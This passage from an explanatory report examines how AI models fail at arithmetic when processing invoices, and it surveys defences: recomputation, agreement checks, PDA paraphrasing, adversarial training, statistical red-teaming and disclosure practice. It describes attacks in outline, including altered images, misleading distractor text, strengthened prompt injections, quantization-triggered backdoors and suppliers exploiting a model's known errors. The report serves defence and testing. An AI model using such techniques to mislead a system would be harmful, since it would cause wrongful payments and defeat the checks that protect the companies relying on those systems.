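4. If the two match, the payment goes ahead. If they differ, it stops and a person looks at the invoice.

A total of $339,342 would differ from the code's result by $10,000 and fail the comparison. The company could skip the comparison and pay the amount the code computed, so that the model's multiplication no longer mattered. But it would lose a useful warning, because whatever disrupted the multiplication may have disrupted the reading too.

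The calculation takes far less than a second and costs almost nothing. The main expense is the time people spend on mismatches. We would expect about 80 from GPT-5.4 in 10,000 multiplications of this size.

Text and pictures on an invoice cannot make ordinary code miscalculate 689 × 478, so an attacker who knows about the check would target the numbers and formula given to the code, or try to stop the code from running.

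### Errors that recomputation misses

If the model misreads 689 as 889 but multiplies correctly, the code also gets $424,942 and the company overpays by $95,600. Balter and colleagues found that models almost never misread clean images, but altered formula images misled ChatGPT far more often than clean ones did. Comparing the quantity and price with the company's own purchase order would catch the misreading. Without such a record, a person has to compare the extracted numbers with the photo.

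The model may also choose the wrong operation. If the invoice grants a 5% discount and the model adds 5% instead of subtracting it, the code computes 689 × 478 × 1.05 and confirms a total of $345,809.10, when the company owes only $312,874.90. A calculator corrects calculation errors but not planning errors like this one. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) separates the two in puzzles where a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. Calculation errors were frequent with both three and four numbers, while planning errors became much more common with four.

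A company whose invoices follow a few standard layouts can write the formulas itself, so that the model only fills in the numbers. A person would then handle any unfamiliar discount or charge.

The check also fails if it never runs, which can happen when a company gives the model a calculator and lets the model decide when to use it. Sato points out that a model may work out a small multiplication without calling the tool and get it wrong.

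### How text models use calculators

Small models often don't call a calculator when they need one. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 4,000 arithmetic problems, ten times each, without tools. They counted a model as needing a calculator for any problem it got wrong at least once. When they then made a calculator available, Qwen3-8B didn't use it on 24% of the problems for which it needed one, and the other three models didn't use it on 70% to 75% of theirs.

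Some skipped calls still led to correct answers, because the count included problems that a model solved nine times out of ten. But the models' activations often showed that a problem was too hard, and most of the mismatches arose because the decision to call didn't follow that signal. If software always runs the calculation, the model no longer makes that decision.

The company's instructions also affect whether a model uses its tools. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a Gemma-3 model never used its calculator under one set of instructions and used it in 12.2% of its outputs under another. A company that changes its instructions should therefore check whether the model still uses the tool.

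Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured how often models used a calculator and how often they answered correctly. In one test, models multiplied two to seven numbers of up to four digits each. Another test was GSM-Hard, a set of 1,319 school word problems with large numbers. The table shows the results for six open models that chose when to use the calculator.

| Model | Products: calculator used | Products: correct | Word problems: calculator used | Word problems: correct |
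|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 100% | 31% | 65% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97% | 100% | 63% | 61% |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 100% | 100% | 56% | 59% |
| Gemma3-27B | 100% | 100% | 94% | 56% |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | 11% | 29% | 5% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 0% | 97% | 2% |

Four of the models got nearly every product right. Mistral rarely used the calculator, and Llama always used it but never gave a correct product. When the researchers required Llama to use the calculator on the word problems, 10 wrong answers became right and 219 right answers became wrong.

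In a third test, squaring numbers of 4 to 40 digits, Qwen3-30B-A3B solved every problem when it could call a calculator freely, but only 21% when it could use the calculator on no more than a fifth of them. The same limit made no real difference on the word problems, where its accuracy was 62% with the limit and 61% without. The model probably struggled to choose the right calculation there, although a cap of 512 tokens per answer may also have lowered its accuracy. Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, which left out many calculator calls that would have helped on the word problems.

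Llama's results don't show which part of the process failed, but two other papers suggest possible causes. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), most of the small models' failed tool calls contained incomplete expressions, such as one ending in a multiplication sign. *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces* (2025) describes a model that sometimes ignored valid results it had received. A payment system can guard against both problems by rejecting incomplete expressions and taking the total directly from the code's output.

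### Tools in multimodal models

Multimodal models have gained less from running code. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two open models that write programs to edit images and do calculations. Each model was run with its tools and again with instructions not to use them. On MathVista, a collection of maths problems with pictures, DeepEyesV2 scored 72.5% with tools and 73.8% without. On MathVerse, a similar collection, it scored 52.2% with tools and 48.6% without.

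Tools also introduced errors. When DeepEyesV2 used a tool on a reasoning problem, its answer changed from wrong to right in 11.4% of cases and from right to wrong in 11.6%, compared with its run without tools. Thyme did better, with 22.0% changing from wrong to right and 3.3% from right to wrong, but it used tools on only 123 reasoning problems. With tools, DeepEyesV2 wrote 8% more tokens on average and Thyme wrote 5% more.

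These results are compatible with the near-perfect products in Wu and colleagues' test, because problems with pictures depend heavily on interpreting the picture, so there may be few calculation errors for a program to correct. But the results show that a tool call is weak evidence that the tool produced the answer. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the model's program only displayed the original image again. An invoice system's log should therefore record the expression and its result, not just that code ran.

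Other tools address misreading. In *AdaptMMBench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models that could enlarge, rotate or brighten parts of an image. On questions about charts, tables and documents, GPT-5's accuracy was 74% without these tools and 86% with them. It was 90% when the researchers supplied the relevant part of the image, already enlarged and corrected. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 78%, 80% and 91% in the same three conditions, so it gained less from using the tools itself.

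Across all the subjects in the test, GPT-5 failed to use a tool on 9% of the questions it couldn't answer without one, compared with 24% for Qwen3-VL-235B and 42% for the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. When GPT-5 did use its tools, it sometimes enlarged the wrong region or applied the wrong correction, and such mistakes accounted for 42% of its errors. On an invoice, the model might enlarge the wrong row and read a clear price for a different part.

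None of these experiments on tool use included an attacker who knew about the tools and tried to defeat them.

### Agreement between answers

In an agreement check, the company asks the model for the same answer more than once and accepts it only if the results match. It can repeat the question, rephrase it, or have the model read the same figures from text and from an image. How well this works depends on how often the model makes the same mistake each time.

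The table shows how many wrong totals would get through a check that compares two answers, for 10,000 multiplications with an error rate of 0.8%. If errors are independent, the chance that both answers to a problem are wrong is 0.008², or 0.0064%. If the model instead fails the same problems in the same way every time, the second answer repeats the mistake. The table treats any two wrong answers as matching, which overstates the misses for independent errors.

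| Type of error | Wrong with one answer | Missed with two answers | Missed with three answers | Cases where two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 80 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 159 |
| Half shared | 80 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| All shared | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

When half the errors are shared, a third answer is almost useless. The last column is also easy to misinterpret. Two answers rarely differ when a model is reliable, but the same can happen when its errors are shared, so a company that sees few differences might wrongly conclude that its model is reliable.

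Errors that a supplier deliberately exploits are more likely to be shared across answers than accidental ones, because consistent failures make better targets. Checking whether answers agree could therefore remove most accidental errors and still miss the one the supplier chose.

Rephrasing the request may keep answers from sharing some errors, since the errors Sato found depended on the wording. Asking a different model may also help, unless the error transfers to that model.

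Comparing an invoice's text with its image mainly helps catch reading errors. Many electronic invoices contain both text and a picture of the page, and an attack on the pixels would leave the text unchanged. But the supplier prepares both, so the purchase order is a better reference. The comparison may also miss multiplication errors, since the model uses the same layers to multiply in both cases.

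Two answers cost about twice as much as one, but a company can avoid most of the delay by requesting them at the same time. People have to resolve the disagreements, and they should also check a random sample of the answers that match. A 5% sample has an 87% chance of including at least one of 40 shared errors. If a supplier has caused only five shared errors, the chance is 23%. When the task is only multiplication, recomputing the result makes these checks unnecessary, so comparing answers is more useful for extracted digits and the choice of formula.

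### A defence against altered images

Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, used agreement between rephrased questions to protect models from altered images. An attacker usually optimises an image for a particular question, so changing the question may weaken the attack. Their method, Paraphrase–Decomposition–Aggregation (PDA), has three steps:

1. A language model rephrases the question in five ways.
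2. It splits each version into three simpler questions, and the multimodal model answers all 15 of them while looking at the image.
3. The language model combines each set of three answers into one, and the majority of the resulting five answers wins.

PDA requires no training and only black-box access. Xu and colleagues tested it on images they had altered using white-box access to LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table shows the model's accuracy on two sets of these images. Self-consistency means sampling several answers to the same question and taking a vote.

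| Defence | Recognising objects (ImageNet-D) | Questions about photos (VQA-v2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 45% |
| Self-consistency | 32% | 49% |
| JPEG compression | 51% | 68% |
| Random changes to the image | 55% | 70% |
| PDA | 57% | 75% |
| Random changes and PDA | 67% | 80% |

Self-consistency helped very little, as one would expect if the altered image misled every sample in the same way. PDA did much better, but it beat random changes to the image by only two points on one set and five on the other. JPEG compression did nearly as well and needs no extra questions.

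PDA raised accuracy on clean ImageNet-D images from 63% to 76%, so part of its gain on that dataset was unrelated to the attack. The drop in accuracy caused by the attack is a fairer measure. PDA reduced that drop from 38 to 19 percentage points on ImageNet-D and from 42 to 12 on VQA-v2.

Xu and colleagues also tested PDA against an attacker who knew how it worked and optimised the images over many possible rephrasings and sets of simpler questions. PDA's accuracy fell only a little further, to a low of 53% on ImageNet-D and 70% on VQA-v2. The attack may not have been as strong as it could be, because targeting the rephrasings and the simpler questions together did less damage than targeting just one of them, when it should do at least as much. Xu and colleagues compared PDA with JPEG compression and random changes only under the ordinary attack, so an attacker who knew about those defences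 might defeat them more easily.

The researchers then showed the images made on LLaVA to closed models. With PDA, accuracy rose by nine points on both sets for GPT-5, nine and six for Claude, and five and ten for Gemini. They don't report these models' accuracy on clean images, so some of the increase may again be a general improvement rather than protection.

The full method took 15.5 seconds per image on LLaVA-1.5-13B, compared with 4.5 seconds without it. A company that processes 10,000 documents one after another would need about 31 more hours. The fastest version took 5.5 seconds, but Xu and colleagues designed it for questions with a fixed list of possible answers. A digit has only ten possible values, so a company might adapt this version by asking about one digit at a time.

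It is not yet known whether PDA can protect numbers on an invoice, because the tests used objects, everyday scenes and captions. A model that misreads an altered 6 as an 8 might still do so when the question changes. Even with PDA, the model under attack answered a quarter of the VQA-v2 questions wrongly, including those it already got wrong before the attack. A person should therefore still check the digits against the photo when there is no purchase order, and a split vote would be a sensible reason to look more closely.

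### Training against distractors

Training can make a model less likely to follow misleading text, such as the irrelevant sentences in CatAttack. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, had models write their own distractions and learn to resist them. For each maths problem, the model makes eight attempts. With different instructions, the same model then writes two misleading hints and makes eight more attempts with each. The reward for writing a hint h for a problem q is the drop in the success rate:

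reward = p(q) − p(q, h).

If the model solves the problem in all eight attempts without a hint and in five of eight with one, the reward for the hint is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. Correct answers earn a reward with or without a hint. The hint-writing and problem-solving roles share weights, so the hints can adapt as the model gets better at resisting them.

The training raised Qwen3-4B's average score on seven sets of mathematics problems without hints from 47.8% to 58.0%. Two standard training methods with the same budget reached 52.1% and 53.7%.

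The table shows results on kinds of changes not used in training. MATH-Perturb changes the problems themselves. The other tests add distracting text, which Gemini 3 Flash wrote using separate instructions.

| Test | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Perturb, simple changes | Accuracy | 93.9 | 97.4 |
| MATH-Perturb, hard changes | Accuracy | 73.9 | 79.1 |
| GSMIR, school word problems | Loss from distractors | 2.96 | 3.05 |
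| MMLU, academic subjects | Loss from distractors | 9.39 | 4.91 |
| OpenBookQA, elementary science | Loss from distractors | 19.03 | 16.21 |

Average accuracy on MATH-Perturb rose from 83.9% to 88.2%, but a model that has become better at mathematics would probably improve on changed problems anyway. The fall in average loss from 10.46 to 8.06 is better evidence of resistance to distraction. Training brought no improvement on GSMIR, the closest of these tests to an invoice with irrelevant text on it, but the loss there was already small, so there was little room to improve.

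The model trained against an adapting opponent that kept producing effective hints throughout. In the second half of training, the current hints still lowered the success rate by more than five percentage points in a fifth of the steps. The held-out distractors were an easier test because Gemini did not optimise them against the finished model. An attacker who could optimise distractors against that model would probably still find some that work.

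Almost all the extra computation happens during training, where each problem takes 24 attempts and two hints instead of eight attempts. Skipping problems the model had already mastered saved an estimated third of the computing time. The model needs no extra step to answer once it is in use. Only companies that can train their own models have this option, and others have to rely on their provider.

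The method also produces a model that writes effective misleading hints. Hints from the trained 4-billion-parameter model lowered GPT-5.1's average accuracy from 39.6% to 35.7% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 78.4% to 73.2%. The experiment had no control using harmless text of the same length, so the added text alone might have caused some of the drop. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this ability "could in principle be redirected to stress other reasoning systems". The hints were mostly half-true derivations, which would be conspicuous in a document such as an invoice for valves.

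Unlike a mismatch or a split vote, training a model to resist distractions gives no warning when a distraction has worked. A company that uses a more resistant model would still need to recompute its totals and have a person check invoices whose numbers it can't compare with an order.

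## Adversarial testing before and after release

A company that recomputes totals and compares invoices with its orders still doesn't know how many wrong payments get through. It can find out by testing the system, but an ordinary accuracy test measures how often the system gets typical invoices wrong, and a dishonest supplier may not send a typical one. The tester has to look for the inputs the system gets wrong most often, both before the company starts using the system and whenever any part of it changes.

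### Defining the harmful error

Most benchmarks score an answer as either right or wrong, so they would treat overpaying for the valves the same as underpaying. They might also score it as a failure when the system stops and asks a person to check an invoice, even though the company wants it to do that.

A company could define a harmful error as an overpayment of more than $100 that goes out without anyone checking it. It should choose the limit before the test, because someone who has seen the results could pick one that makes the system look safe. The tester should also save the digits the model extracted, the formula it chose and the output of any code it ran, so the company knows which part to fix.

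### Varying load, format and type of input

Balter and colleagues independently varied the length of the numbers, the zeros in them, how they were written, and the type of input. This factorial design can reveal combinations that are worse than their separate effects would suggest. The table shows the error rates that their curves predict for Grok 4.20 at C = 36.

| | Typed | Image |
|---|---|---|
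| Numerals | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| Words | 2.7% | 21.4% |

Starting from typed numerals, switching to words adds 0.7 percentage points to the error rate, and switching to an image adds 7.0. If the two effects were additive, images of words would have an error rate of 9.6%, but the curves predict more than twice that. A tester who changed only one thing at a time would have missed the worst combination.

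An invoice test might combine three loads, two layouts and three types of input (electronic text, a clean image and a photo of creased paper), which makes 18 combinations. Balter and colleagues left handwriting and screenshots of spreadsheets to future work, so a company that receives invoices in those forms has to add them to the test itself.

Problems with the same load can also differ in difficulty. Balter and colleagues' study of heuristics included pairs of similar problems that differed in a single cue, such as whether a number was close to a round one. A tester could likewise compare, for example, 299 × 478 and 289 × 478, which both have a load of 36. If the model failed far more often on numbers just below a round hundred, the company would know to check orders of 299 or 399 more closely.

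### Fresh problems and misleading cues

A fixed list of problems becomes less useful once it is public, because a model may have seen the answers in training. New problems are easy to generate. For example, there are 266,085 different multiplications of two three-digit numbers without zeros, ignoring order, so a random sample of 300 covers only about 0.1% of them. The company can reuse its generator for every test and keep the problems private.

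The test should also include cues that could mislead the model, such as trap problems, irrelevant sentences, printed instructions and slightly altered photos. The tester should compare each altered invoice with the original and with a randomly altered version, as in a test of transfer.

If an invoice contains both text and a picture, the tester should alter each separately and then both together. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks, that an attack on one type of input can succeed even when another still contains the correct information. Researchers have also built attacks on several types of input at once, so a defence tested against only one type at a time may not stop them.

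Vassilev and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose a defence also try to break it. This takes time, and many defences look strong until someone tries an attack their designers didn't foresee. A company could give the job to someone who didn't build the system but knows how its checks work. That person would try, for example, to make the model misread a digit, since recomputation wouldn't catch the mistake.

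### The whole system and its updates

The tester should run the invoices through a copy of the complete system, with its tools and checks but no connection to the bank. Testing only the model can be misleading. Suppose the model gets 80 totals wrong in 10,000 invoices, and a software fault makes the system skip the recomputation for a random 5% of invoices. About four wrong totals would get through. A test of the model would find 80 errors, most of them harmless, and a test of the recomputation code would find none.

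A new version of the model is a reason to repeat the test, as are changes to the instructions, the image processing or the limit on answer length. Companies also compress models by storing the weights at lower precision (quantization), which makes them cheaper to run. Vassilev and colleagues report that compressed models keep the weaknesses of the originals and can gain new ones. An attacker can also prepare a model that looks harmless at full precision but becomes harmful when someone compresses it. A company should therefore test the compressed version that it runs.

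Comparing two versions of a system can take thousands of trials. If an update doubled the error rate from 0.8% to 1.6%, a tester would need about 2,900 fresh problems for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. With 300 for each, the expected numbers of errors are 2.4 and 4.8, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Giving both versions the same private problems makes the comparison more precise, because neither version can get an easier set.

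### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a system makes no harmful errors in 300 independent trials. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%.

The tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, because a system with a higher rate would have made at least one error in more than 95% of such tests. For larger tests, dividing 3 by the number of trials closely approximates the upper limit.

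| Trials without an error | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) | Wrong payments this would allow in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A system can score perfectly on 300 trials and still have a real problem. If its error rate were 0.8%, the rate predicted for GPT-5.4 on multiplications like the invoice's, it would make no mistakes on the test 9% of the time.

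The trials also have to be independent. Thirty photos of each of ten invoices are not 300 independent trials, because a model that misreads one photo of an invoice will often misread the others. The result applies only to the mix of invoices in the test, and a supplier may be able to choose a different mix.

For example, suppose the tester divides the invoices into ten equal groups by layout and load. The system gets every invoice right in nine groups and 90% right in the other one. Its average accuracy is

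(9 × 100% + 90%) / 10 = 99%.

If a supplier sent invoices only from the weak group, the system would get 10% of them wrong, ten times the average rate. The company should therefore check the accuracy for every group, especially the worst one.

Testing each of the ten groups separately requires more trials. With 300 trials there are only 30 in each group, and the weak group would show no errors 4% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that each group's error rate is below 1%, the tester needs 300 trials without an error in every group, or 3,000 in total. To be 95% confident about all ten groups at once, the tester needs about 530 error-free trials in each, or 5,300 in total.

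Small groups can also produce false alarms. If all ten groups have a true error rate of 2% and each is tested in 30 trials, there is a 72% chance that at least one will show two or more errors, making its error rate look more than three times as high as it is. The tester should give a suspicious group a new set of problems before drawing conclusions.

However testers group the problems, they may miss the group in which an attacker would find a failure. The error that Sato found in GPT-5.2, on 127 × 82, would not be noticeable in the overall result for a group of thousands of similar problems. Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt can bring that behaviour out. They still consider testing worthwhile because it can make an attack too difficult for many would-be attackers, but they advise organisations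 that rely on models for important decisions to consider other measures too. For multiplication, an obvious measure is to recompute the answer.

### What official frameworks require

Four official US and EU frameworks deal with AI testing, but none specifically requires a test of numerical accuracy under attack. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, comes closest.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the instructions for a high-risk AI system to state its level of accuracy. The system must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its output. Where appropriate, its security measures must deal with "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". But the article doesn't mention arithmetic, set a minimum accuracy or specify a number of trials. A provider could apparently publish the system's accuracy on clean inputs and describe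 its defences separately, without measuring accuracy under attack.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act leaves much of the detail to others and directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a guide from a German research institute, lists documented error rates and reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions as evidence of compliance. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in the article and try to connect its legal terms with those that machine-learning researchers use.

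It is unclear whether Article 15 would apply to a supplier who exploits an error the model already makes. The company has invited the supplier to send invoices, so the supplier may not count as unauthorised. A genuine invoice for 689 valves at the agreed price is not obviously an input designed to cause a mistake, even if the supplier chose the order hoping to cause one. Article 15 would apply much more clearly to an altered photo.

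The invoice system probably isn't high-risk. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. A bank's system that works out an applicant's income from photographed payslips would be more likely to qualify. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives a date of 2 August 2028.

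The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published by the Commission on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter is meant for the few companies whose models could pose systemic risks. A Commission press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gives chemical and biological weapons and loss of control over a model as examples of these risks. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the chapter is relevant to providers of such models and "not AI systems", so the company that pays the invoices would have no duties under it.

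For those risks, though, the code requires demanding tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), evaluators have to match the abilities of people who might misuse the model, and can use methods such as fine-tuning. Balter and colleagues call for similar testing of arithmetic. The code also requires independent outside evaluators, but the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes exemptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe enough and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator.

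Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The controls are supposed to monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and to keep models from accessing computer systems in unintended ways.

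The companies later agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor could examine arithmetic as one of a model's capabilities, but the accord doesn't require it. Even then, the audit would cover the model and not the invoice system that another company built around it.

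NIST's taxonomy is also voluntary, and it deliberately avoids recommending how much risk an organisation should accept. It lists public benchmarks for vulnerability to attacks, mostly for jailbreaks or prompt injection. It also says that a lack of reliable benchmarks often makes it impossible to compare results from different papers.

For now, the company can mostly decide for itself whether to test its totals against an attacker. It could require this testing in its contract with the system's supplier, which could also define harmful error and set a minimum number of trials for each group.

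### Publishing tests and data

A company that wants to run such a test can start with the 10,000 problems that Balter and colleagues released. They also link to an interactive leaderboard of models. A dishonest supplier can get the same material, which is one reason to keep diagnostic tools and data private.

The argument for publishing is that others can check and reuse the work. A buyer can test two models on the same problems before choosing one, and researchers can compare new defences on the same data. Outsiders can also look for mistakes in the original study, for example by checking the puzzling average load in the heuristics experiments against the data files.

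The argument against publishing testing tools and results is that attackers can use them too. Some artists protect their pictures with software that poisons the data of anyone who trains on them. Vassilev and colleagues warn that this software increases the risk of large-scale attacks on image models. A leaderboard could also help a supplier decide which model to target. Publication helps attackers faster than it helps companies that don't follow the research, and an attacker needs only one company that hasn't added a check.

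The disagreement depends largely on how much work a release saves attackers and researchers. A few lines of code can generate 10,000 multiplications and their answers, so withholding the benchmark would delay an attacker very little. Rendering the images and recordings takes somewhat longer, but the supplier can photograph an invoice. Researchers would find the benchmark much harder to replace, because they all need to use the same problems. The case for releasing it therefore seems strong.

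The balance is different for material that took a long search to produce. Labunets and colleagues needed many hours to strengthen each prompt injection, and publishing the finished text would save an attacker that time. A list of multiplications that a particular company's invoice system gets wrong would be even more useful, because the attacker would already know that the errors occur in that system. The trap problems fall in between, since they took some thought to design but someone who understands multiplication could write similar ones.

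Researchers can publish the generator, the test design and the accuracy for each group, while keeping a set of problems private for later tests. They can also hold back inputs that work against a named system until the people responsible for it have had time to fix it.

### Reporting flaws to providers

Security researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they report a serious flaw privately, give the provider time to confirm and fix it, and then publish the details. Some companies also pay for reports through bug bounties. Vassilev and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2024 announcement that it was expanding its bug bounty for model safety. According to HackerOne's *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, the EU code reflects many recommendations from a set that included vulnerability disclosure and bug bounties, though HackerOne sells such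 services and has an interest in promoting them.

The reporting process worked for the loss values that Google's fine-tuning service revealed, although Google took more than four months to restrict the service. That flaw was in a feature Google could change. Arithmetic errors are harder to report because there may be no single feature to fix, and a provider may treat them as ordinary inaccuracy rather than a security problem. One wrong multiplication result is easy to confirm, but it doesn't show how often the model gets similar multiplications wrong or whether anyone could profit from the errors.

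A useful report would include the exact model version, the instructions and the limit on answer length. It would also give the number of trials and harmful errors in each group, and the error rate on unaltered invoices. Including the generator would let the provider create new examples of the same failure.

The person who finds the flaw may also have to tell both the model's provider and the company that runs the invoice system. The provider can improve the model for all its customers, but this could take months. In the meantime, the company can add a recomputation, and only it can correct any faulty check of its own.

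After the provider announces a fix, the tester should try new problems from the same group as well as the reported ones. A model that has learned only the reported answers would get 127 × 82 right but could still fail on similar problems.
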